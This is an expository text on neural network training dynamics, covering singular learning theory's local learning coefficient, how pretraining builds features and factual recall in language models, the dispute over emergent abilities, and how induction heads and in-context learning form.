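Researchers can calculate from the data which pattern a linear network will learn first and roughly when. Transformers have no such formula, and a plateau in their loss curve does not by itself show that the weights are near a saddle point.

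### Counting the weights that work

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics, compares solutions by how many nearby weight settings are almost as good. A solution is degenerate if the weights can move in some directions with little or no change in the loss. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, introduced a measure of this for individual solutions. Take all the weights near a solution whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than $\epsilon$, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume they fill. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume usually follows

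$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. (In some cases there is an extra logarithmic factor.)

In a model with a single weight $w$, a loss of $w^2$ stays below $\epsilon$ when $w$ lies between $-\epsilon^{1/2}$ and $\epsilon^{1/2}$, a range of width $2\epsilon^{1/2}$. For a loss of $w^4$, the width is $2\epsilon^{1/4}$. The coefficient is the exponent of $\epsilon$, so it is 1/2 for the first loss and 1/4 for the second.

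| Tolerance $\epsilon$ | Width for $w^2$ | Width for $w^4$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 3.2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 0.00000001 | 0.0002 | 0.02 | 100 |

Both minima are at $w=0$ with zero loss, but the flatter one occupies more volume, and its relative advantage grows as the tolerance shrinks. The coefficient is also the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights each time the tolerance is halved, so Lau and colleagues treat it as a measure of complexity. It is $d/2$ for an ordinary statistical model with $d$ parameters, but can be much lower for a neural network because many changes to the weights don't change the output.

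The link to what a model learns comes from Bayesian inference, which spreads probability over all possible weights and raises it for those that fit the data. For $n$ training examples, the theory gives each neighbourhood of a solution a cost, the free energy:

$$F \approx nL + \lambda \ln n$$

$L$ is the average loss per example, and the neighbourhood with the lowest free energy gets most of the probability. If two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower coefficient is more probable once there is enough data. If their losses differ, more data can change which one is more probable. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) describes a toy network with one solution of loss 0.0687 and coefficient 7, and another of loss 0.0482 and coefficient 8.5. With 100 examples, their free energies are about 39 and 44, so the simpler first solution is more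 probable. With 10,000 examples, they are about 752 and 560, so the more accurate second solution is more probable.

Unlike Bayesian inference, gradient descent follows one path from one starting point, and it may never come near the solution with the lowest free energy. Wang and Murfet say that the correspondence between the two has some theoretical and experimental support but remains a hypothesis. The coefficient also cannot distinguish every pair of solutions. In the model with $a+b=3$, every solution has a coefficient of 1/2 because the loss has the same shape all along the line. The solutions still differ on new inputs.

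### What the coefficient has tracked

Researchers estimate the coefficient by randomly shifting a trained network's weights near their final values and measuring the average rise in loss. A small rise means a low coefficient. Lau and colleagues applied this to an image classifier and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower coefficients and better test accuracy. Training loss was near zero for most of the networks, so it could not have shown the difference.

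This measure can be estimated without knowing the algorithm the model ends up learning, unlike the progress measures for modular addition. Hoogland and colleagues estimated it throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters and no MLP layers. They marked a boundary wherever the estimate briefly levelled off, then looked for changes inside the model between the boundaries.

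| Training steps | Change in the model |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | Learns common sequences of three and four tokens, and begins to use position |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Forms attention heads that look at the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Forms induction heads |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

The early stages agree with the order that Belrose and colleagues found in Pythia. Training with other seeds gave similar stage boundaries. In a second transformer, a model of about 50,000 parameters that learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input, the coefficient fell for a long stretch late in training. Over that stretch, the model got worse at handling unusually large inputs but better at handling typical ones.

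Hoogland and colleagues drew the boundaries first and then searched for changes to match them, which is a weaker test than predicting a change in advance. They leave open whether degeneracy causes the changes or merely accompanies them. The falling coefficients also fit the theory poorly, because saddle-to-saddle dynamics and the standard examples of Bayesian transitions both describe growing complexity. A fall at constant loss would lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation an open problem. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, also calls the validation preliminary and the networks relatively small, although related estimators have identified tens of thousands of candidate structures in a language model with a billion parameters.

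### How much the outcome varies

Training runs that start from the same checkpoint can end with different mechanisms, as McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT did. Researchers can compare two such runs by mixing their weights in varying proportions and measuring the loss of each mixture. If the loss stays low for every mixture, the two networks are linearly mode-connected, and researchers usually describe them as sharing a basin. Biderman and colleagues cite work by Juneja and colleagues and by Li and colleagues in which runs fell into clusters that generalised differently and corresponded to separate basins and different internal mechanisms.

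Linear connectivity is still an imperfect guide to whether two solutions compute the same function. In the model with $a+b=3$, the solutions (2, 1) and (1, 2) are linearly connected, since every mixture of them also fits the data, but they disagree on new inputs. In a two-layer linear network that should reproduce its input, the weights $a=b=1$ and $a=b=-1$ compute exactly the same function but aren't linearly connected, because halfway between them both weights are zero and the network outputs zero.

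Results also look more consistent when described in general terms than in detail. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to combine two operations from a set, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. All the networks converted each operation into a matrix, multiplied the two matrices, and gave the highest score to the answer whose matrix matched the product. The rotation algorithm for modular addition is a special case of this method, since rotations can be written as matrices. But several families of matrices work, and which ones a network used, how many it used, and the order in which it learned them varied with the seed and the settings. The main network for five objects used two of the six non-trivial families, and it learned one at around epoch 250 and the other at around epoch 50,000.

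A change in the architecture or settings can alter the algorithm itself, as Zhong and colleagues found for modular addition. In language models, Biderman and colleagues report that high-level mechanisms stay fairly consistent across checkpoints and model sizes while the particular neurons involved fluctuate. In some cases, though, even the high-level mechanism varies, and behaviour on unusual inputs varies with it. Pythia's learning curves are steady across seeds, but this is only limited evidence that the models share a mechanism, because the curves record which statistics a model has learned, and models with different mechanisms can learn the same statistics.

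### Predicting the choice

Biderman and colleagues judge theories of training by whether they let researchers predict a property before a run ends, intervene when a run is going wrong, and eventually design training that produces the property they want. Scaling laws already predict the loss of a large run from its size and computing budget. Distributional simplicity bias predicts that a new language model will learn token frequencies before pairs, and pairs before triples. It does not predict whether a network will end up counting brackets or checking how they nest.

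For a few networks, researchers can calculate the local learning coefficient without any training. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, derived it for two-layer networks whose neurons square their input. With $K$ neurons and addition modulo $p$, a typical solution has

$$\lambda = \frac{K(3p-1)}{2}$$

as long as the network is not too wide. Each neuron has $3p$ weights but contributes only $3p-1$ to the count, because doubling its input weights and dividing its output weights by four changes nothing. A solution that in effect uses fewer neurons has a lower coefficient.

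Cullen and colleagues describe grokking as a move from a memorising solution with a higher coefficient to a generalising one with a lower coefficient. The theory can be used to rank the two solutions but not to predict when the move happens, because that depends on the optimiser's path between them. They therefore track the coefficient during training to see when generalisation begins.

Wang and Murfet used the theory to change the outcome of training. Re-weighting the training data changes the coefficient of each solution, so they calculated how much each bracket string affected the coefficients of the nesting rule and the counting rule. The two effects differed most for strings that were almost nested or had almost equal counts. When they retrained networks on data modified using these results, the share of networks that learned each rule shifted. In a 3-million-parameter language model,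 they made the induction circuit form sooner by giving more weight to the tokens most closely tied to it, and delayed or prevented its formation by giving those tokens less weight.

These experiments were new training runs with an effect chosen beforehand, which makes them stronger evidence than matching stages to a finished curve. But the bracket experiment started with two known solutions, and the language-model experiment with a circuit that earlier studies had described. Nobody has a list of the mechanisms that could fit the data used to pretrain a large model.

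## What pretraining builds in a language model

During pretraining, a language model has only one task: predicting the next token in text that people wrote. The text has no labels for the subject of a sentence, whether a statement is true, or what kind of person is writing. Models still learn a good deal about all three, because this information helps them predict the next token.

### The next-token loss

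The cross-entropy loss of a text with $T$ tokens is the average of the losses on its tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Take the text "The teachers near the desk are very tired". A model that looks only at the previous word will tend to expect "is" after the singular noun "desk", while a model that keeps track of the subject will expect "are". With some made-up probabilities, the losses on the last three words are:

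| Next word | Probability, previous word only | Loss | Probability, subject tracked | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| are | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| very | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| tired | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| Average | | 3.07 | | 2.47 |

At each position, the derivative of the loss with respect to a token's logit is $p - 1$ for the token that came next and $p$ for every other token, where $p$ is the probability the model gave that token. In the model that ignores the subject, the derivative for "are" is −0.95, so gradient descent pushes that logit up and all the others down. Backpropagation carries these derivatives back through the network, and any weight that could have raised the logit for "are" changes a little, even if it has nothing to do with subjects and verbs.

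The loss cannot fall to zero, because people's words are only partly predictable. If $q$ gives the true frequencies of the next token in some context, the expected loss is

$$-\sum_x q(x)\ln p(x) = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ depends only on the text, so training can reduce only the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. If two words each come next half the time and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the expected loss is 1.20, of which 0.69 is entropy and 0.51 is KL divergence.

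### Facts and authors

Learning facts lowers a model's loss, just as learning syntax does. After "James Zhu was born in", a model that spreads its probability evenly over 200 equally common cities has a loss of $\ln 200 = 5.30$ on the city. A model that has stored the birthplace can have a loss close to zero.

The author is a less obvious case, since a text rarely states what kind of person wrote it. Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026), in *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, treat a text as the product of hidden variables that influence many of its tokens. With a single hidden variable $z$, the best possible prediction is

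$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_z P(x_t \mid z, x_{<t})\,P(z \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far. The second factor is a guess about $z$ based on that text.

Let $z$ be the author's profession in a collection of medical texts, half written by doctors and half by patients. Suppose doctors follow "he suffered a" with "myocardial" 60% of the time, and patients 1% of the time. Without evidence about who is writing, the best probability for "myocardial" is 0.305, which gives a loss of 1.19 when that word comes next. If earlier sentences make a doctor 95% likely, the probability rises to 0.57 and the loss falls to 0.56.

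Rohweder and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model that minimises the next-token loss must combine evidence about the hidden variable from separate parts of the text. The proof describes the best possible predictor, and a real model may fall well short of it. They also did not test for authorship in particular. Barez and colleagues describe persona directions, which are directions in activation space for traits such as sycophancy. These directions fit the idea, but their existence doesn't show that pretraining formed them.

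### Why statistics come first

Language models fit the frequencies of single tokens before those of pairs, as Belrose and colleagues found in Pythia. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result from the gradient, for transformers that have attention layers but no MLP layers and start from very small weights. After $s$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, each type of weight matrix is close to a corpus statistic multiplied by a small coefficient. The coefficients below are approximations for large $s$.

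| Matrix | Coefficient | Value when $s\eta = 0.05$ | Corpus statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $s\eta$ | 0.05 | Which token directly follows which |
| Value | $(s\eta)^2/2$ | 0.00125 | Pairs, combined with which tokens occur earlier in the text |
| Query and key | $(s\eta)^4/8$ | 0.0000008 | A further combination of the same two |

The output matrix can lower the loss by itself, because the residual stream already holds the current token. The value matrix gets a useful gradient only once the output matrix has grown, and the query and key weights get one only once both of those matrices have grown. Two-layer linear networks start slowly for the same reason.

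These early statistics already reflect some of what words mean. Tokens with similar predecessors, such as "car" and "truck", end up with related weights, and so do words that occur in the same passages, such as a country and its capital. The proof covers only the start of training, but Im and colleagues found that the learned weights stayed close to their formulas for some time after that.

### From tokens to concepts

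To see what forms after this, researchers need saved checkpoints. Each Pythia model has 154 of them, from the random start to step 143,000. A sparse autoencoder fitted to one checkpoint works less well on another, so Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used a crosscoder, which reads the activations of 32 checkpoints together and produces one shared list of feature strengths $f$. It then rebuilds the activations of each checkpoint $\theta$ with a separate matrix:

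$$\hat{a}^{\theta} = W^{\theta} f + b^{\theta}$$

Each column of $W^{\theta}$ is a feature's direction at that checkpoint, and $b^{\theta}$ is a constant vector. A sparsity penalty shrinks the column at checkpoints where the feature is absent, so the column's length indicates how strongly the feature is present. Ge and colleagues checked this with linear probes trained separately on each checkpoint. Probe error tended to be lower when the column was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

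Ge and colleagues divide pretraining into a statistical phase and a feature phase, based on Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In the statistical phase, the loss fell fast and the models' predictions came close to the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs in the training data. Some features were present at random initialization and gradually faded, but most of the others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training.

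Among the features that followed in the larger model, those that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Those that detect a repeated sequence or depend on the wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues also had another language model rate the complexity of 100 features from the smaller model, and the more complex ones tended to peak later. The correlation was only 0.31, so timing accounts for about a tenth of the variation in complexity.

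Other studies broadly agree on this order. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found features in Pythia, present after both one and four billion training tokens, that detect word endings such as "-ans" and "-ists". Barez and colleagues cite work by Inaba and colleagues in which surface features form before abstract features and cross-lingual ones, which respond to the same content in several languages. They also report that the order in which models learn words depends mainly on word frequency, whereas for children concreteness and word length also matter.

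In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint in turn, starting each autoencoder from the weights of the previous one. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, features for single tokens, such as "century", were present in the first checkpoint. Features for concepts, such as user authentication in computer code, formed gradually out of what looked like noise.

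The early token features may not show that the model has learned anything. The first checkpoint is an untrained network, which already gives every occurrence of "century" the same starting vector, so a sparse autoencoder can find that regularity before training. The gradual growth of concept features is stronger evidence, because Xu and colleagues also measured it without relying on anyone's interpretation of the features. For each feature in the final model, they took the 25 passages that activated it most and calculated how similar the model's activations on those passages were at earlier checkpoints, compared with random passages. For most concept features, the similarity started low, rose smoothly and levelled off. Because the passages were chosen using the final model, this method misses features that formed and later disappeared.

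Features also change direction while keeping their meaning. Ge and colleagues found that a typical feature's direction before step 1,000 was nearly perpendicular to its direction afterwards, and that it then kept turning slowly. According to Xu and colleagues, this drift continues after a feature's meaning has settled and stops only late in training. A steering vector taken from one checkpoint may therefore fail to act on the same feature in the next.

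*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) reports that features in two small Pythia models appear, disappear and reorganise about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. By the end of that first 1%, a group of about 50 long-lived features is largely in place, and the rest of the model's representations organise around it.

### How a model learns facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on invented biographies, which let them control every fact in the data. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, including a birthplace and an employer, and each person's attributes were independent of one another. The researchers tested the models on people from the training data, using wording that had never been used for that person, so a model could not pass by repeating a memorised sentence.

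The model first quickly learned how common each birthplace or employer was overall. Its loss then stayed flat at the entropy of those frequencies, the lowest loss possible without information about individuals. It began to connect names with attributes only after this plateau, whose length increased almost in proportion to the number of people. The same phases appeared with other learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes, and even in networks with recurrent layers instead of attention.

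Earlier research had described how a trained model recalls such a fact. An early attention layer gathers the parts of the name at the name's final token. MLP layers then add what they have stored about that person, and a late attention layer carries the relevant attribute to the position where the model must predict it. Zucchet and colleagues argue that the plateau lasts while the late attention step is forming. Until the model attends to the name, the gradient from a wrongly predicted birthplace goes mostly to irrelevant tokens, and the MLP layers get little information about whose birthplace it was.

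To test this, they saved a model's attention patterns at various stages and then trained new models from scratch with those patterns in place of their own. Patterns from later in the plateau made the new models learn faster, and patterns from after the plateau eliminated it. But patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained network. At that stage the model attended mainly to words that show which kind of attribute comes next, which helped it predict overall frequencies but drew attention away from the name.

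The experiment is good evidence that attention was the bottleneck. The plateau may also have a statistical cause, because a model has to train on several biographies of the same person before that person's attributes stand out from chance. This would explain why the plateau grows with the number of people.

How often each person appears also affects how quickly the model learns. Zucchet and colleagues made the person ranked $k$ appear with a probability proportional to $1/k^{\alpha}$, so everyone is equally likely to appear when $\alpha = 0$. The plateau was shortest with $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.8. With 1,000 people and $\alpha = 0.7$, the most common person appears in about 4.2% of biographies and the rarest in about 0.03%, compared with 0.1% each when $\alpha = 0$. Frequent names help the model form the recall circuit, which then works for everyone. After the plateau, however, the model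 learns the rare people slowly. Starting with a small group of people and adding the rest later avoided much of this trade-off.

As soon as the models could recall facts about the people in their training data, they also began to give confident wrong answers about people who were not in it, though with less confidence than they showed for familiar people. All these results come from small models and artificial text. Zucchet and colleagues expect ordinary text to produce similar plateaus for individual skills, but they did not test this.

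### What a falling loss can hide

Two models can predict text equally well and still have different skills. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained four models with 254 million parameters on about 100 billion tokens of ordinary text. Three had first trained on artificial data. The table gives each model's final perplexity ($e$ raised to the power of the loss) and average accuracy on 17 language tasks.

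| Training before ordinary text | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.183 | 77.3% |
| Sorting and set operations | 11.088 | 76.8% |
| Nested brackets | 11.074 | 80.3% |
| Logical derivations | 11.074 | 87.4% |

The last two models have the same perplexity but differ by 7 percentage points in accuracy. The gap may be somewhat exaggerated, because Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one of the three models with artificial data reached 80%. All four models levelled off at about 80% on a standard grammar test after 10 to 25 billion tokens, but their scores on the 17 tasks kept rising until the end of training.

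A behaviour can also get worse while the loss improves. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, gave Pythia models unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands a drink to someone, whose name the model has to supply. Pythia-160M began near chance. At step 2,000 it gave the correct name (Mary in this example) a higher logit than the other name in only 31.7% of sentences, but that share later rose to nearly 100%. Its loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text fell steadily from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Nine more training runs with different seeds, data orders or starting weights all had the same dip in performance.

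At the low point, a group of attention heads copies the repeated name to the output. When Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' output with its average on sentences without a repeated name, the model's preference shifted towards the right answer. When they changed only the name that the heads read at John's first mention, the output changed to match the new name.

In the finished model, another head lowers the logit of the repeated name. At the low point, this head gave less than 1% of its attention to the repeated mention. Putting its final weights into the early checkpoint produced 35 to 68% of the improvement expected from the rest of training, depending on model size. Copying therefore developed before the mechanism that corrects it. Names often recur in ordinary text, so copying them probably lowered the average loss even while it produced wrong answers here.

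The role of the activations at the second "John" also reversed. At the low point, replacing them with random values of the same overall size raised the average gap between the right and wrong logits from −0.75 to +0.17. After training, the same replacement lowered the gap from 3.79 to −0.34. Testing only the finished model would not have shown that these activations hurt performance earlier in training.

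At the low point of the dip, Pythia-160M gave John a higher probability than Mary, but both were low (2.4% and 1.2%), so in normal use it would usually have continued with some other word. Similar reversals occurred in two GPT-2 training runs and in OLMo, another openly released language model, though Dahiya and Blondin do not assume that the circuits are the same.

The parts that carry out a task can also change when the behaviour doesn't. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tigges and colleagues in which the components behind an algorithm changed during training while the algorithm stayed the same. Ge and colleagues found a similar change in how a model processes sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark phrases like "near the desk", and the largest contributor to the right verb shifted among three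 of these later features. A description of the algorithm may therefore stay true for longer than a list of the heads or features that implement it.

### The dispute over abrupt abilities

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Wei and colleagues reported many of these emergent abilities in 2022, but Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the choice of metric can create the jump. For example, suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts only if all ten are right. If the model gives each correct token the same probability, its chance of getting the answer right is that probability to the tenth power, which can rise sharply even when the per-token probability rises steadily.

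| Probability per token | Loss per token | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 34.9% |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 73.7% |

The model improves steadily from row to row, but someone who saw only the last column might think that an ability had appeared suddenly. Barez and colleagues accept that this explains some of the reported cases. It does not explain all of them, because later studies found sharp changes in continuous measures, in the losses on individual examples and inside the networks. In 2026, for instance, Kangaslahti and colleagues grouped examples whose losses changed in similar ways and found concepts that a model had learned abruptly without a visible jump in its overall loss. In models that predict masked words, attention heads that follow syntax formed during a sharp drop in the loss,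 before scores on a grammar test improved. Suppressing these heads delayed the improvement.

A model's average loss can fall smoothly even if the model learns many individual skills abruptly. Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a model learns many separate skills, each possibly in one jump, and that some skills are needed more often than others in the data. As an illustration, suppose the $k$-th most common skill accounts for a share of the avoidable loss proportional to $1/k^2$, and the model learns the skills in that order. After 10 skills, 5.8% of the avoidable loss remains, after 100 skills 0.6%, and after 1,000 skills 0.06%. Learning the 101st skill lowers the avoidable loss by only 0.006% of its starting value. That drop would be too small to notice on a graph of the average loss, but the loss could change dramatically on the few examples that need the skill.

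The original dispute was about models of different sizes, while much of the later evidence comes from following a single model through training. Zucchet and colleagues suggest how the two may be connected. In their experiments, the length of the plateau depended more on the data than on the size of the model. Larger models usually train for longer, so they may get past a plateau where a smaller model stopped, making the ability appear to come from size.

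## How the ability to learn from a prompt forms during training

Language models acquire in-context learning during pretraining, without being explicitly trained for it. Researchers measure the ability in two ways. One is few-shot accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly after a prompt with worked examples of the same task. The other is how much the model's loss falls from near the start of a text to late in the text, where the model has more context to use. The choice matters because the two measures can depend on different attention heads.

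### The induction circuit

Suppose a text begins A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token. C followed the earlier B, so C is a reasonable guess for the next token. A transformer can make this guess with two attention heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds the previous token's identity to the residual stream at the current position.

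| Position | Token | Added by the previous-token head | Match for a query about B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Nothing useful | No |
| 2 | B | "A came before" | No |
| 3 | C | "B came before" | Yes |
| 4 | A | "C came before" | No |
| 5 | B | "A came before" | No |

In the later layer, the induction head's query at position 5 encodes the current token, B. The head's keys encode what the previous-token head added, so the query matches the key at position 3. The value at position 3 encodes the token there, C, and the head's output raises the logit for C.

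The circuit needs both layers because the starting vector at position 3 encodes C but not the B before it. The circuit also works for tokens that never occurred together in training, since the match depends only on whether two tokens are the same. Researchers therefore look for induction heads by giving a model a random sequence of tokens twice in a row, because token patterns memorized in training don't help to predict the second copy.

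The circuit can also use partial matches, which help when exact ones are too rare to rely on. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) studied sequences in which the next token depends on the last few. They proved that the circuit can weight each earlier position by how much of its context matches the current context, and found the predicted attention patterns in trained transformers. Suppose each matching token multiplies a position's weight by 7.4. One earlier position matches both of the last two tokens and was followed by C, and three others match only one and were followed by D. The weights are then about 55 for C and 22 for D, so C gets 71% of the total.

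### A sudden change early in training

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning by the gap between a model's average loss on the 50th token of a text and its average loss on the 500th. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. The final gap was about the same in models of very different sizes.

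Induction heads formed in the same window. The training loss had a small bump there, where it fell more steeply than just before or after. One-layer models, which cannot form the circuit, had no bump and never learned much from context. Predictions for individual tokens also changed as expected. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, a model got better at completing the name "Dursleys" when it reappeared. It got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" had come before "Dursley".

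Timing alone cannot show that induction heads caused the improvement. Models might learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms. To test the link, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that the circuit was easier to form. They replaced the key $k_j$ at each position $j$ with a mixture of that key and the one before it:

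$$k_j^{\text{new}} = s\,k_j + (1-s)\,k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own $s$, between 0 and 1. The "smeared key" at position 3 in the example contains some information about B, so an induction head can find that position without a previous-token head. This change let one-layer models acquire in-context learning, and models with more layers acquired it earlier than before.

This is good evidence that limited access to the previous token had been holding the ability back. In small models without MLP layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning, as measured by the score. Olsson and colleagues did not run this test on their largest models, and they describe the evidence there as correlational. They also point out that the score could stay constant even if the mechanism changed later in training.

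### Smooth parts behind a sharp change

The abrupt start may come from several parts that are useful only together. Two-layer linear networks have plateaus for this reason, since each weight changes slowly until the other has grown. Suppose a network multiplies three weights, with a target of 1 and the same squared-error loss. If all three start at 0.1, each changes slowly at first. If two already have their final value of 1 and the third starts at 0.1, the third initially changes about 90 times as fast, and the loss falls smoothly.

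In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied how induction heads form in a two-layer transformer without MLP layers. Each training sequence showed two handwritten characters with labels, followed by a query character from one of the two classes. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the network could find the right one only in the context. It first learned to limit its answers to the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy. After a plateau, its accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

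To separate the parts, Singh and colleagues clamped some of them. From the first training step, they fixed the relevant activations at the values a finished circuit would produce and let the network learn the rest. The network in these runs had only one active head in its second layer.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Fall in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Previous-token step, matching, copying | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
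| Previous-token step | Matching, copying | Sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Previous-token step, matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| Previous-token step, copying | Matching | Close to smooth |
| Previous-token step, matching | Copying | Smooth |

Copying can also cause delays, though earlier accounts treated it as easy and concentrated on how the circuit finds the right position. The network took longer to learn copying, but not matching, when there were more possible labels, while adding more classes of character slowed only matching. Both changes delayed the sudden drop in loss, and the full network's loss curve could not have shown which part was responsible.

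In the full network, several of the eight second-layer heads became induction heads. The strongest one alone gave about 98% accuracy, and the other seven together did about as well. Networks trained with a single second-layer head also learned the task, but more slowly. The extra heads therefore speed up training, even though the trained network doesn't need most of them.

### A theory of the timing

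For a simplified transformer, researchers can use the gradient to work out how the circuit forms. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that is given $N$ item-label pairs and asked for the label of one of the items. The model has two attention layers and a linear output layer. Each attention layer appends its output to the stream instead of adding it, which keeps different kinds of information separate.

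If each item is a vector of length $D$, this model has $28D^2$ weights, or 114,688 when $D = 64$. Muşat and colleagues proved that training can change them in only 19 independent ways for any $D$. The proof relies on symmetry. Rotating all the items, or all the labels, produces equally likely data, so the average gradient has no preferred direction. This keeps many blocks of the weight matrices at zero and leaves only one or two adjustable numbers in each of the others. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero and that every step uses the average gradient over all possible data.

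In experiments, only three of the 19 numbers grew large, and together they make up an induction head. The first, $\alpha$, makes each label attend to the item before it. The second, $\beta$, makes the query attend to the label that has retrieved the matching item. The third, $\gamma$, sends the retrieved label to the output. When Muşat and colleagues trained these three and held the other 16 at zero, the circuit formed slightly faster.

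They then proved, for a more restricted version of the task, that $\gamma$ always develops first, followed by $\beta$ and then $\alpha$. Before training, each attention layer just averages over the context. The correct label makes up roughly $1/N$ of that average, so $\gamma$ gets a gradient proportional to $1/N$. The gradient for $\beta$ depends on that weak signal and on an equally weak one from the first layer, so it is proportional to $1/N^2$. Once $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are in place, $\alpha$ gets a strong gradient and grows quickly. The total time therefore grows with $N^2$, so doubling the number of pairs in a long context makes the circuit take about four times as long to form.

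The parts of the circuit may form in a different order on ordinary text. In Hoogland and colleagues' small language model, heads that attend to the previous token appeared before induction heads, whereas in this theory the previous-token step comes last. One likely reason is that knowing the previous token already helps a language model predict common three-token sequences, but in Muşat and colleagues' task it doesn't help until the rest of the circuit has begun to form.

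### Which training data produce the ability

All these synthetic tasks forced the network to use its context, but with ordinary text a model can often predict the next token from information stored in its weights. Chan, Santoro and colleagues therefore trained 12-layer transformers on data that allowed either strategy in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022). Each sequence contained eight labelled characters followed by a query character. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise the labels.

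In what Chan and colleagues called bursty sequences, the query's class appeared three times among the eight examples. They tested in-context learning with new characters that had randomly assigned labels, and in-weights learning with familiar characters whose class did not appear in the context.

Burstier sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600, which made each class rarer, had the same effect. Neither property was enough by itself. In-context learning also improved when a class could have different labels in different sequences, and when the images within a class varied more. The last result surprised Chan and colleagues, because more varied images make the task harder. The variation seems to have hindered memorising more than it hindered use of the context.

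Text has similar properties. A surname may appear ten times in one news article and almost never elsewhere, so the article itself is the best source of information about that person. Many words also change meaning with context but keep one meaning within a passage. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) summarizes this research by noting that, without such properties, in-context learning appears much later or not at all. Muşat and colleagues suggest that bursts may help by bringing related items closer together, effectively shortening the context.

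In these first experiments every class was equally common, and no network was good at both kinds of learning, though large language models clearly are. Chan and colleagues got a network to do both by making the $k$-th most common class appear with a probability proportional to $1/k$, which is roughly how word frequencies are distributed in many languages. With 1,600 classes, for example, the ten most common would make up about 37% of the data. The network memorised the common classes but never the rare ones, and used the context for others. In-weights learning was worse with a more even distribution, and in-context learning was worse with a more skewed one.

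The architecture mattered as well. Recurrent networks with the same number of parameters did not learn from context on the same data.

### Why the ability can fade

In some of these runs, the network relied on the context at first and on its weights later. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found this shift from in-context to in-weights learning across a range of model sizes and datasets. It happened while the training loss kept falling.

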